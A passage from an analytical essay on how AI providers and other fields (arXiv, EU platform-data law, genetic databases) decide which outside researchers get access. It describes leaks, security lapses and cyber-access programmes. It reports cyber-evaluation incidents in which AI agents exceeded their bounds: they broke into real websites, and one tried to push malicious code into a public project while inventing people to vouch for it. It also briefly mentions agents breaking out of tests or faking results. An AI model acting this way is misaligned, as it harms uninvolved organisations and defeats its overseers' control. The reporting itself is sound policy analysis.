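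People who join a programme as individuals also leak. In November 2024, a group of artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, gave the public access to it in protest at what they saw as unpaid publicity work. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* put the group at around 20. OpenAI had asked testers to use the tool responsibly and not to share confidential details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The artists apparently took part as individuals, though some may have had employers.

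SiliconANGLE's *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI’s Sora video generator* (2024) reported that OpenAI ended the leak after about three hours. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own servers. Meta could not do the same with LLaMA once people had downloaded the weights. The harm a leaker can do therefore depends heavily on whether the provider hands over a copy of the model, regardless of the leaker's affiliation.

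### Weak security and honest mistakes

Affiliation might help to screen out people with bad intentions, but many breaches happen without bad intent. Hurel and colleagues list accidental exposure and stolen credentials as risks separate from model theft. Preventing them depends on training, equipment and monitoring, which a respected organisation may not have.

METR is among the most established evaluators, and its security controls contributed to a SOC 2 certification. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server whose login check had failed without warning. An attacker stole a key to METR's account with a model provider and used it for three weeks (METR, 2026). The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, equal to 600 of the usual $1,000 awards to safety researchers. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its own experiments used so many credits. The provider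 had also donated the credits, so METR didn't receive a bill that could have alerted it to the theft. At the time, METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

METR's internal barriers limited the damage. The researcher had no access to confidential data or unreleased models, so the key worked only on public models. An independent researcher with a $1,000 award might have separated public from confidential access less carefully, but could not have lost $600,000.

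Two months later, an independent security researcher privately reported a different problem to METR. A flaw in its public website made it possible to reach unpublished test results, including some from models that were not public. METR took the service offline and paid the researcher a reward. Hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. "Independent" here means independent of METR, so the researcher may well have had an employer, and METR is an evaluator, not a provider. But the researcher needed no privileged access to find a weakness that a certified organisation had missed.

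The most serious recent cases involved official testers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside partners had run cybersecurity tests in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries. One partner, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), could switch off the filters that providers use to block cyberattacks because it was a "trusted testing partner". It also gave the AI agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

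According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A project maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledged several mistakes. Some instructions misled agents into treating the task as impossible to solve within its scope. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It had also judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

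The other partner, Irregular, had meant to keep its tests offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. In one test, the name of an invented company matched a real web domain, and models broke into the real site. Anthropic, which had also asked Irregular to test its models, reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that six runs had led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, and blamed the error on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

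Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to human error. It also notes that such evaluations typically have to be finished in 48 to 72 hours. Deadlines that short probably made it harder to check the setup carefully.

Nothing suggests that anyone at AISI or Irregular meant harm, so a check on their motives would have cleared them both. Their standing helped them get models with fewer safeguards, but it didn't ensure that their tests were safe. An independent researcher running the same tests at home might have done worse, with no security team to notice the traffic. A provider worried about that should ask who will monitor the test and what systems the model can reach, and AISI's experience suggests asking established institutions too.

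### Tracing and punishing a breach

The accountability argument could still hold if institutions make breaches easier to trace and punish. The best evidence that they do comes from outside AI. UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, gives access only to researchers affiliated with a recognised research organisation, and the organisation must sign a contract. In April 2026, UK Biobank learned that people in China were offering its data for sale online.

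UK Biobank (2026) traced the listings to approved projects by comparing samples with its own records. In two of the three cases, the lead researcher said that an unregistered person at the hospital had used a registered researcher's account. One was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. The hospitals could identify both people, and UK Biobank banned the institutions involved, but it could not verify much of what the institutions told it. Its independent adviser noted that UK Biobank might never have known about the sales without an anonymous tip-off.

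The table compares how these breaches came to light and what followed.

| Case | How the breach or its source came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | A public link; the files reportedly contained a tracing code | Takedown requests; no visible action against the leaker in the first days |
| Mistral | A public copy with a watermark | The chief executive blamed a customer's employee |
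| METR's stolen key | METR noticed unusual usage | METR revoked the researcher's access and tightened its rules |
| AISI | A security alert | AISI stopped the tests and planned an outside review |
| Irregular | Anthropic's review of old test runs | Irregular disabled the affected test; its partnerships continued |
| Sora | The artists announced it themselves | OpenAI cut off all early users |
| UK Biobank | An anonymous tip, then matching of data samples | Bans for institutions; suspension of the platform for everyone |

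Marks in the leaked copies, or the provider's own records, were often as useful for tracing a leak as the recipient's institution was. A provider could put the same marks in an independent researcher's copy. Institutions helped more once an investigation began. METR and AISI had staff and outside specialists who could examine what had happened, and the Chinese hospitals could question their own people.

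Punishment was less consistent. The public response to Mistral's leaker was so mild that one participant in *Might consider attribution*, a thread about the leaked model, called it "the funniest pull request of all time" (a pull request is a proposed change to shared files). OpenAI and Anthropic said they looked forward to working further with Irregular. METR also kept its standing, and by November it was one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Providers can punish individuals directly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew access from participants in its cyber programme.

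Leniency may be sensible when the cause is an honest mistake, because evaluators who expect to lose their access over an error have less reason to report it. Anthropic described its approach as a blameless postmortem, meaning a review that looks for causes instead of culprits. But if institutions are treated leniently, their advantage is that they can disclose and repair a breach, not that they are easy to punish.

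Institutions also vary in how much they disclose. AISI published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection. Irregular gave no total, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward as saying that nothing in Irregular's account was "falsifiable by an outside reader". The article also reports that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they notified regulators. Even AISI, which found the problem on 28 July, did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's biology contract allows only 24 hours for notification.

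UK Biobank's experience shows that a contract deters little if nobody enforces it. About 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted the data. When UK Biobank did act, it suspended its platform for everyone, and researchers who had done nothing wrong reported that they had missed thesis deadlines or were at risk of missing them.

### The missing denominator

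These cases can't show whether affiliated researchers are safer than independent ones. That would require comparing the number of breaches per person with access in each group. Providers don't publish how many recipients of each kind they have had, or how many behaved well.

The same incidents can support opposite conclusions if we don't know how many recipients were in each group. Suppose affiliated recipients had caused five breaches and independents one. If there had been 2,000 affiliated recipients and 100 independents, the breach rates would be 0.25% and 1%, making the independents' rate four times as high. If there had been 1,000 independents instead, their rate would be 0.1%, lower than that of affiliated recipients.

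Independent researchers have rarely had access to models with safeguards turned off, so they have had few chances to cause an incident like AISI's. A fair comparison with affiliated recipients would count months of access to similar models for similar work.

Some reports do give incident rates, but per run rather than per evaluator. AISI found unauthorised actions in about 8% of its runs, while Irregular put its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The lower rate doesn't show that Irregular was more careful, because the tests and the models' internet access were different. Rates per run also don't show how many evaluators would have made the same mistake.

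UK Biobank comes closer to giving a rate, because it emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed its platform. Three listings would be about one for every 9,500 researchers. But at least two of the people responsible were not registered, so they may not be among the 28,582, and other sales may have gone unreported. UK Biobank also does not admit independent researchers, so affiliated researchers cannot be compared with them.

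Around 20 of "hundreds" of artists took part in the Sora leak, which would be between 2% and 10%. They acted together over a shared grievance, so the leak is closer to one incident than to 20 and is a poor guide to how often an independent safety researcher would leak a model.

The count of breaches is unreliable because a stolen account worth $600,000 attracts more attention than one worth $1,000, and because METR and AISI chose to publish detailed accounts that other organisations might have kept private. Both probably make affiliated bodies look worse than they are. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Better tracking would improve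 the count, but comparing affiliated researchers with independents would also require providers to publish who had access, to what and for how long.

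## Routes now open to people without an institution

Several access programmes already accept people without an employer. Instead of an institution, they rely on a government document, a record of finding flaws, an employee of the provider, or a fellowship that has accepted the researcher. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest in cybersecurity, where individuals can now apply for models with fewer safeguards.

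### A verified identity

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can look the same whether the person wants to repair them or exploit them, so a filter that stops attackers also stops some defenders. OpenAI therefore planned to refuse fewer requests from individuals who passed an automated identity check, and to let researchers or teams who needed a more permissive model ask to join an invitation-only tier.

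Two months later, OpenAI defended this approach with arguments that would also apply against many affiliation requirements. In OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised "clear, objective criteria and methods" such as identity checks, and wrote that it did not think it appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The 17 participants it named two days later, in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), were mostly large banks, technology companies and security firms.

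The programme is now part of Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that OpenAI added two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a repair holds. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks on systems, and it opens up specialised cyber models. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI takes them through these steps:

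1. Subscribe to an eligible paid plan. Applicants must be at least 18.
2. Turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with at least two more secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key, a small device holding a credential that nobody can copy.
3. Pass an identity check.
4. Choose which key to use for Daybreak and wait for the result, which may still be a refusal.

None of these steps requires an employer, and having one can be an obstacle. Advanced Account Security isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts or accounts on an email domain that an organisation has claimed, so a researcher whose university has claimed its domain might have to apply from a personal account.

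OpenAI added the security key requirement later. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that individual members would need a key by 1 September, but OpenAI's current terms set the deadline at 1 October. The rule makes approved accounts harder to steal or resell, and a professor's account could be stolen or resold as easily as that of someone working alone.

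Under OpenAI's terms at the end of November, Blue reduces refusals for individuals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models, keep their standard safeguards unless the user belongs to an organisation approved for Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red, but OpenAI has given some of them access as exceptions. Shortly before Astra's release, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would be able to use its full power.

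Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, for people whose security work its filters interrupt. In October 2026, the program replaced its single level of access with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Independent researchers, software maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who earn rewards for reporting flaws) apply as individuals and can get only Defense Access. They need a paid plan, proof of identity, a description of their security work and a declaration that they meet the tier's security rules. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days.

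Individuals do better with Anthropic than with OpenAI in one respect, because Defense Access includes Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Six months after Anthropic limited an earlier Mythos model to about 40 companies, an individual with a paid plan could apply to use its successor. The two higher tiers are open only to organisations, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

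Defense Access has stricter account rules than an ordinary subscription. Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access. Participants' API keys, the codes that let a program use the model, expire every seven days, and from 15 December participants must stop using them entirely. The thief who took METR's key in March used it for three weeks, and a seven-day limit would have cut off that use much sooner.

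Freelancers may find the scheme less useful. It covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and security work for customers needs separate approval. Only an administrator of an approved organisation can apply for that approval, and a company officer has to sign off. Someone who works alone testing clients' software would probably not qualify, and it is unclear how the rule applies to bug bounty hunters, who mostly look for flaws in other people's products.

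These programmes help an AI safety researcher only when the project is also security work. Someone using their own machines to test whether an AI agent could break out of a sealed-off computer might qualify for either programme, but someone studying whether a model deceives its users would not. Anthropic's credit programme for alignment researchers does not give people access to a model with fewer safeguards if they verify their identity. Anthropic refers people whose experiments might break its usage policy to a bug bounty or to a collaborator on its staff.

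Cybersecurity may have come first partly because it has more customers. OpenAI hoped to verify thousands of individual defenders, whereas there are probably at most a few hundred independent safety researchers. A cyber reviewer can also ask a fairly clear question, whether the applicant owns the system or has permission to test it. Research meant to draw out a model's most dangerous knowledge has no system owner who could give that permission.

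### Losing access in August

Automated checks can go wrong and leave individuals with what may be little recourse. In mid-August 2026, people began reporting that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the access had worked for more than a month and then stopped without an email or warning. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users and told this person to apply again. The new application failed, and support said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Another participant exchanged more than 20 messages with AI support without learning the reason. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user described losing access one day after receiving the welcome email.

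OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologizes for the error but doesn't describe the issue or say how many people were affected.

This wording suggests that the fault may have been in the original approvals. If so, some of these people were first approved without a proper check, and rejecting them the second time could have been correct. Stricter rules could also explain the rejections. OpenAI judged the new applications under its current requirements, and Mitchell had reported in July that the company was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. The applicants couldn't find out which explanation applied to them, because support staff don't disclose the checks behind a result.

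An organisation with an eligibility problem can ask its OpenAI account team about it, while an individual can only contact a support desk that cannot override eligibility decisions. For someone halfway through a project, this difference may matter as much as the rules for getting access.

The forum posts come from people who lost access and chose to complain, so they don't show how often the checks fail. But even a fairly accurate check makes many mistakes at this scale. If it wrongly rejected 5% of 2,000 honest applicants, 100 people would need a second review.

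### Results

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model past its filters on a wide range of forbidden questions. Researchers apply through a form, and Anthropic sends invitations through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Accepted researchers receive a set of harmful questions about biology and free use of a model with the same filters as Anthropic's most advanced public one. The size of the award depends on how detailed and accurate the model's forbidden answers are.

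The terms don't mention an employer. They also give no criteria for acceptance, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's reviewers look only for skill or also prefer people from organisations they know.

The top award is a poor substitute for a research grant, even though it is almost as large as some six-month grants. A researcher could spend six months finding only narrow jailbreaks and earn nothing. Participants may also use the free model only for authorised attacks on its filters, not for other safety research.

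Confidentiality is a bigger drawback for someone trying to build a reputation. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, under which they may reveal that the programme exists and that Anthropic selected them. They need Anthropic's permission to describe the filters, the questions or the model, or to publish a jailbreak they found through the programme, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy is sensible while a jailbreak still works, and even a fixed one might work on another company's model. But independent researchers often lack the publications that reviewers of access applications look for, and a successful bounty hunter may have only their participation to show.

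### An employee who knows the researcher

Only an Anthropic employee can start a request for the company's close-collaborator exemption, so the employee in effect vouches for the researcher. The exemption should stop Anthropic from suspending the researcher for prompts that look like an attack, but Anthropic doesn't promise a model that refuses less.

An employee who has worked with someone for months probably knows more about their honesty and care than a reviewer could learn from a university email address. The employee also risks their own reputation by vouching for that person. Such a recommendation is better evidence of trustworthiness than a passport, which confirms someone's identity but reveals little about their intentions.

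Very few people can get such a reference, though. The rule favours former colleagues of Anthropic's staff, past fellows who had an Anthropic mentor, and people who live near the field's main offices in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. A good researcher in another country, or one whose topic nobody at Anthropic is studying, may never meet a suitable employee. The exemption is also awkward for anyone who wants to test the company's safety claims, since they would need an employee's help.

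### Fellowships and other hosts

Fellowships are one way to meet such an employee, and they provide the money and supervision that many independent researchers lack. OpenAI, Anthropic and MATS all run them.

| Programme | How it chooses | Length | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Research ability ahead of credentials; references | Just under five months | Stipend, mentor, computing support, API credits |
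| Anthropic Fellows Program | References, technical tests, interviews | Four months, sometimes longer | $3,850 a week in the US, mentor, about $15,000 a month for computing |
| MATS | AI-assisted screening, then mentors' rankings | 10 to 12 weeks, then 6 to 12 months for most fellows | Stipend, mentor, computing budget, office |
| MATS Residency | Quality of past work ahead of credentials | 6 to 24 months | Research support and an institutional setting |

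The two companies' fellowships give little access that a customer couldn't buy. OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship in April as a pilot for outside researchers and said that fellows would have no access to internal systems. Anthropic expects its fellows to work mainly with open models and public interfaces. Its fellowship has a computing budget of about $60,000 over four months, 60 times Anthropic's usual award of credits, so money is no longer an obstacle for many projects. The fellowship doesn't sponsor visas, and fellows must already have permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

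Neither company's announcement gives a selection rate, but MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, a rate of about 5.5%. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a forum comment by someone at MATS, the rate was 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage in 2025.

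In 2026, MATS used an AI model to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then used AI models to score the rest. For experimental research, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from soft skills. Mentors ranked the applicants who got through. An institutional affiliation didn't earn points directly, but it may have helped people gain the research experience that did. If applications named institutions, the models may also have favoured well-known ones, as AI reviewers of papers do.

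Rejected applicants have some reason to try again. Mentors ranked 15.2% of applicants who had applied to an earlier programme and 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS notes that returning applicants may differ in other ways, since those who came close the first time are probably more likely to return.

MATS has a limited number of mentors and turns away about 19 of every 20 applicants, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether they would misuse a model. A provider that accepted fellowships as the only alternative to employment would exclude nearly all of these applicants, whereas an identity check doesn't limit how many people can qualify.

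More than 40% of Anthropic's earlier fellows received a full-time offer from the company, and employees can use models and systems that hardly any outsiders see. When the fellowship ends, the others lose its funding and their formal tie to Anthropic, but they leave with a mentor who might vouch for them and usually with a paper, since more than 80% of fellows produced one.

MATS fellows can keep their affiliation for longer. MATS reports that about 75% continue into the funded extension, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work. Those who continue have roughly 9 to 15 months in total, enough to apply for and use OpenAI's credits if OpenAI counts MATS as a research organisation. University programmes would remain closed to them, because MATS does not issue student cards and is not part of the University of California, Berkeley, although many of its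 fellows work in the city.

The MATS Residency is for experienced researchers and comes closer to a permanent affiliation. MATS opened applications in August 2026 for up to 30 residents a year, with the first due to start in early 2027. One track offers a two-year staff position to people who need an institution to develop their own research agenda but don't fit an academic career. Each resident's plan covers ethics review where relevant, which people working alone often find hard to arrange. Thirty places would be substantial if there are between 50 and 250 independent researchers, though academics on sabbatical and recent PhDs will also compete for them.

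Some organisations, such as the Ronin Institute and IGDORE (the Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education), offer independent scholars in any field an affiliation without a fellowship. A researcher could name one of them on a form that asks for an institution, and a reviewer might accept it, but the provider would learn little from the name alone about the risk of granting access.

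### How far each route reaches

The table shows where each route falls on the ladder of access. The third rung is a model with some safeguards removed, the fourth is a model the public can't buy, and the fifth is a view of the model's internals.

| Who or what vouches | What an individual can get | Highest rung | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check at OpenAI | Fewer refusals for defensive security work | 3 | Standard safeguards on the newest models |
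| Identity check at Anthropic | Fewer blocks on security work, and Mythos 5.1 | 3 and part of 4 | No access to the two higher tiers |
| Bug bounty | Free use of a public model to attack its filters | 2 | Results stay confidential |
| Anthropic employee | Exemption from the usage policy | 3 | The researcher must already work closely with the employee |
| Fellowship | Funding, computing and a mentor | 2 | Few places, and the support is temporary |

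None of these routes by itself gives an individual a model's weights or training checkpoints. An independent researcher who wanted to repeat the study of o3's training would have to join OpenAI or an organisation it already works with.

The cyber programmes show that providers can process applications from individuals at scale. OpenAI has used automated identity checks for individuals since the February launch, and Anthropic expects to answer within seven business days. The companies have not published how many individuals they approved or what share later misused their access, so outsiders cannot judge how well the checks identify safe people. The programmes do show that two providers consider the risk from verified individuals acceptable for some capabilities. This weakens the case for requiring an affiliation for less dangerous kinds of access, such as credits for a model with all its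 safeguards on.

Both companies' written rules still reserve the riskiest access for organisations, and both companies also check those organisations. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business verification followed by internal checks on eligibility and suitability, after which an administrator chooses which staff can use the tools.

This pattern fits the earlier screening example if the provider thinks independents remain somewhat riskier after a check. In that example, independents who passed were worth admitting only while the possible harm stayed below a certain multiple of the benefit. The companies may also want an administrator who can remove a user quickly, or they may find 100 employees of one bank easier to deal with than 100 strangers. If OpenAI gives Red access to a freelancer who has registered a one-person company, the rule is mostly about paperwork, but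 if it rejects them, it probably wants users to have colleagues and supervision.

OpenAI has also narrowed what individuals can apply for, while Anthropic has widened it. In April, OpenAI invited people who had already passed its checks to request GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, and listed researchers among those who might receive it first. By November, individuals could no longer apply for the equivalent tier. Anthropic kept its higher tiers for organisations but opened a Mythos model to individuals.

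## How other fields decide who counts as a researcher

Other fields had to decide who counts as a researcher before AI companies did. The paper archive arXiv and the United Kingdom's official statistics scheme can both accept people with no employer. An EU law on platform data gives them access only to the less sensitive data, and most large genetic databases still require an institution's signature.

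### A colleague's word at arXiv

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review. Anyone posting in a subject for the first time needs an endorsement, which usually means that an established author in that subject has approved them. This affects independent AI safety researchers directly, because reviewers of access applications often look for publications.

A newcomer without an institution goes through these steps:

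1. Start a submission and choose a subject category. arXiv then emails the newcomer an endorsement request.
2. Look up related papers on arXiv and follow a link below each abstract to see which of its authors can endorse.
3. Send the request to one of them, preferably someone who already knows the newcomer, with a draft of the paper.
4. Submit the paper if the endorser agrees. Volunteer moderators can still decline it.

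arXiv endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the subject, posted between three months and five years earlier. The number varies by field, and arXiv sets it so that any scientist who has been active for a few years should qualify. The three-month minimum prevents newly admitted authors from immediately admitting friends.

An endorser should know the person or look at the paper, and should check that the paper suits the subject. They don't have to read it closely or confirm that it is correct, but they should refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field. An endorsement shows that someone can take part in a scientific discussion, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would keep a secret or protect a password.

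Until January 2026, people with an email address from a known university or laboratory could usually skip this process. Singh (2025) interviewed arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, about the weakness of that shortcut. Ginsparg and his son had asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. It produced a complete paper and directions for submitting it to arXiv. When they asked whether a lack of expertise would matter, it advised registering with an institutional email. Singh called such addresses unreliable signals, since alumni and hospital staff can have them too, and suggested that a person should vouch for every first-time author.

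arXiv adopted much the same rule about three months later. As Jones (2026) reported, since 21 January first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field even if they have a university address. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who holds a senior editorial role at arXiv, described the change as an attempt to stop a rising tide of fraudulent submissions.

An institutional email can still help a mathematician post to arXiv. Under the rules in *Math Endorsement*, arXiv may automatically endorse an account whose owner has both an institutional email and a claim to a paper that a co-author submitted. A mathematician who co-authored a paper and then left academia would have to find an endorser before posting alone, while a co-author who stayed at a university might not.

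Independent researchers generally needed a personal endorsement under the old rule too, so the change mostly removed an advantage that university newcomers had over them. But it also sent many more people looking for endorsers, who have little to gain from helping a stranger. Monperrus, who receives many requests, has a three-step protocol that begins with an identity-verified LinkedIn profile. At least one astronomer refuses all requests.

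Someone who can't find an endorser has few other options. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher with a disability describes asking arXiv for an accommodation in January and proposing a provisional route in which arXiv's own staff would review the paper. Support staff replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that arXiv keeps no list of potential endorsers beyond what is on its site. This is one person's account. It shows what can happen when a system relies on volunteers to vouch for people and none of them has to reply, but it doesn't show how many good papers arXiv loses this way.

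### The pressure on an open archive

The new rule did not stop the growth in submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Singh puts the September 2025 figure at about 26,000. Submissions grew by about 26% in the first year and about 55% in the second, although the stricter endorsement rule was in force for most of the second year. The September 2026 figure might have been even higher without the rule, since AI writing tools were improving quickly.

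Endorsement screens new authors but does little to limit submissions from people who have already passed. In 2025, Ginsparg blamed the surge mainly on new authors, but a year later Boboris reported a sharp rise across open archives in the number of submissions per author. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every author, however established, to two new submissions a month, calling the limit a stopgap. A cap on each author can't hold down the total if there are enough authors, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that about 42,000 new papers still arrived that October.

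arXiv has also made the penalties harsher. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. This penalty falls on the authors, including the co-authors. An endorser who vouches badly can lose the right to endorse, which may not bother someone who found the requests a nuisance.

In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said the archive originally relied on reputational risk. Its first users were professional researchers whose colleagues would notice if they kept posting bad work. Newcomers have less reputation to lose, and their papers still get a closer look than those of established authors.

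### Platform data in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest social networks and search engines to share data with researchers. Article 40 sets separate rules for public and non-public data, and more researchers qualify for the public data.

A regulator must approve researchers who want access to non-public data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists affiliation with a research organisation as the first condition. Researchers must also be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. EU DisinfoLab (2025) also lists requirements to show that the researcher can protect the data and that the request is necessary and proportionate.

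The law uses the EU copyright directive's definition of a research organisation. The organisation's main goal must be research or research-based teaching. It must also either operate not for profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company with decisive influence over the organisation must not get preferential access to its results. These conditions separate public-interest research from commercial research, but they also exclude people who work alone for the public good.

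Civil society groups can qualify as researchers if they do research in the public interest, according to the Center for User Rights. In its example, a German group that wants to study how a platform based in Ireland targets political content applies to the German regulator. That regulator checks that the application is complete and forwards it to the Irish regulator. If the Irish regulator approves the researchers, it asks the platform for the data on their behalf. A regulator therefore decides who gets the data, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI themselves decide which outsiders may study their models.

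The European Commission published the detailed rules for this procedure on 2 July 2025, in a delegated act that supplements the Digital Services Act. The Bulgarian regulator CRC dates its entry into force to 29 October. The delegated act sets out how to apply and how platforms must document their data. It also allows the regulator to require a secure processing environment, where researchers can analyse sensitive data without taking a copy. The delegated act could not remove the affiliation condition, because that is in the Digital Services Act itself.

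Independent researchers and journalists can object that the condition concerns their employer's legal form, when the other conditions already cover their motives, funding and security. A regulator could ask a freelancer for the same data protection plan it asks of a professor. The best reply is that an organisation can pay for secure equipment and be held liable under data protection law if someone leaks personal data, while a freelancer may have neither the equipment nor the money.

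Joining a team is a partial way round the condition. AlgorithmWatch's *A guide to the EU’s new rules for researcher access* explains that a team can include journalists if the main applicant is a researcher who meets the criteria. An independent researcher who knows a willing academic may therefore be able to take part, but can't lead the project.

Researchers outside Europe have a different complaint. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) examines the challenges the law poses for researchers and civil society groups in the Global Majority, which roughly means Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, notes that access doesn't in principle depend on where researchers are, but their research must be about risks in the EU. A university researcher in Nairobi could therefore request data to study a European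 election but not a Kenyan one.

The rule for publicly accessible data, such as public posts and how many people reacted to them, omits the affiliation condition. It covers researchers "including those affiliated to not for profit bodies", and keeps the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and proportionality. AlgorithmWatch's (2025) guide to this route is written for nonprofit staff, including journalists. Read literally, the rule also covers someone who belongs to no organisation.

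For public data, however, researchers apply to the platform, not to a regulator, and a platform has little reason to help people who might embarrass it. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. So dropping the affiliation condition helps independent researchers only if the platform follows the law.

It is too early to judge the vetted route by the research it produces, but Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) provides some evidence of who expected to use it. Of the respondents, 82% were from universities and other academic institutions, 12% were from nongovernmental organisations, and the remaining 6% were independent researchers or staff of companies and government agencies. The survey probably understates independent researchers' interest, because people who can't apply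 have little reason to answer a survey about applying.

### Signed claims about genetic researchers

Genetic databases are hard to share because a genome can identify a person even without a name attached. Data holders traditionally chose between open access, which lets anyone use the data, and controlled access, in which a committee reviews each project. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, proposed an intermediate level called registered access.

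Registered access has three stages. The system first authenticates users by confirming who they are. Users then attest that they are genuine researchers or clinicians and agree to basic terms, such as not trying to identify anyone. Finally, the system authorises them to use every dataset at that level, so they don't need a new review for each project.

This level can be used for a Beacon, a service that answers yes or no when a user asks whether any genome in a collection has a particular variant. A single answer reveals almost nothing, but in 2015 Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante showed that someone who already had a person's genome could find out whether that person was in a collection of 1,000 people with about 5,000 questions. If everyone in the collection had the same disease, that would reveal the person's diagnosis. Registration ties the questions to a named account, so the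 operator can notice or limit a long series of them.

The Global Alliance also developed a digital passport that lets researchers reuse these checks elsewhere. The passport holds "visas", which are digitally signed claims about the researcher. Each visa records the claim, its date and the organisation that vouches for it. It can also record whether the claim came from the researcher, a peer, an official with authority to bind the institution, a data access committee or an automated system. The database's software checks the signature and then applies its own rule, such as accepting only claims from the past year.

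The passport separates claims that an affiliation requirement combines, and only some of them need an institution.

| Claim in the passport | Who can sign it | Does the researcher need an institution? |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts belong to the same person | The login service | No |
| The person accepted the terms of use | The researcher | No |
| The person is a genuine researcher | An institution, or a peer if the database accepts one | Usually |
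| The person holds a particular post | The institution | Yes |
| The person may use a certain controlled dataset | The committee for that dataset | Often, because the committee may require an institution to co-sign the application |

The last row is the main obstacle for an independent researcher. To use controlled genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health, a senior researcher must apply and an official who can bind the institution must co-sign, accepting responsibility on its behalf for how its staff use the data. Since January 2025, approved users have also had to confirm that the computers holding the data meet a federal security standard, which is easier for a university's IT department than for an individual working on their own laptop.

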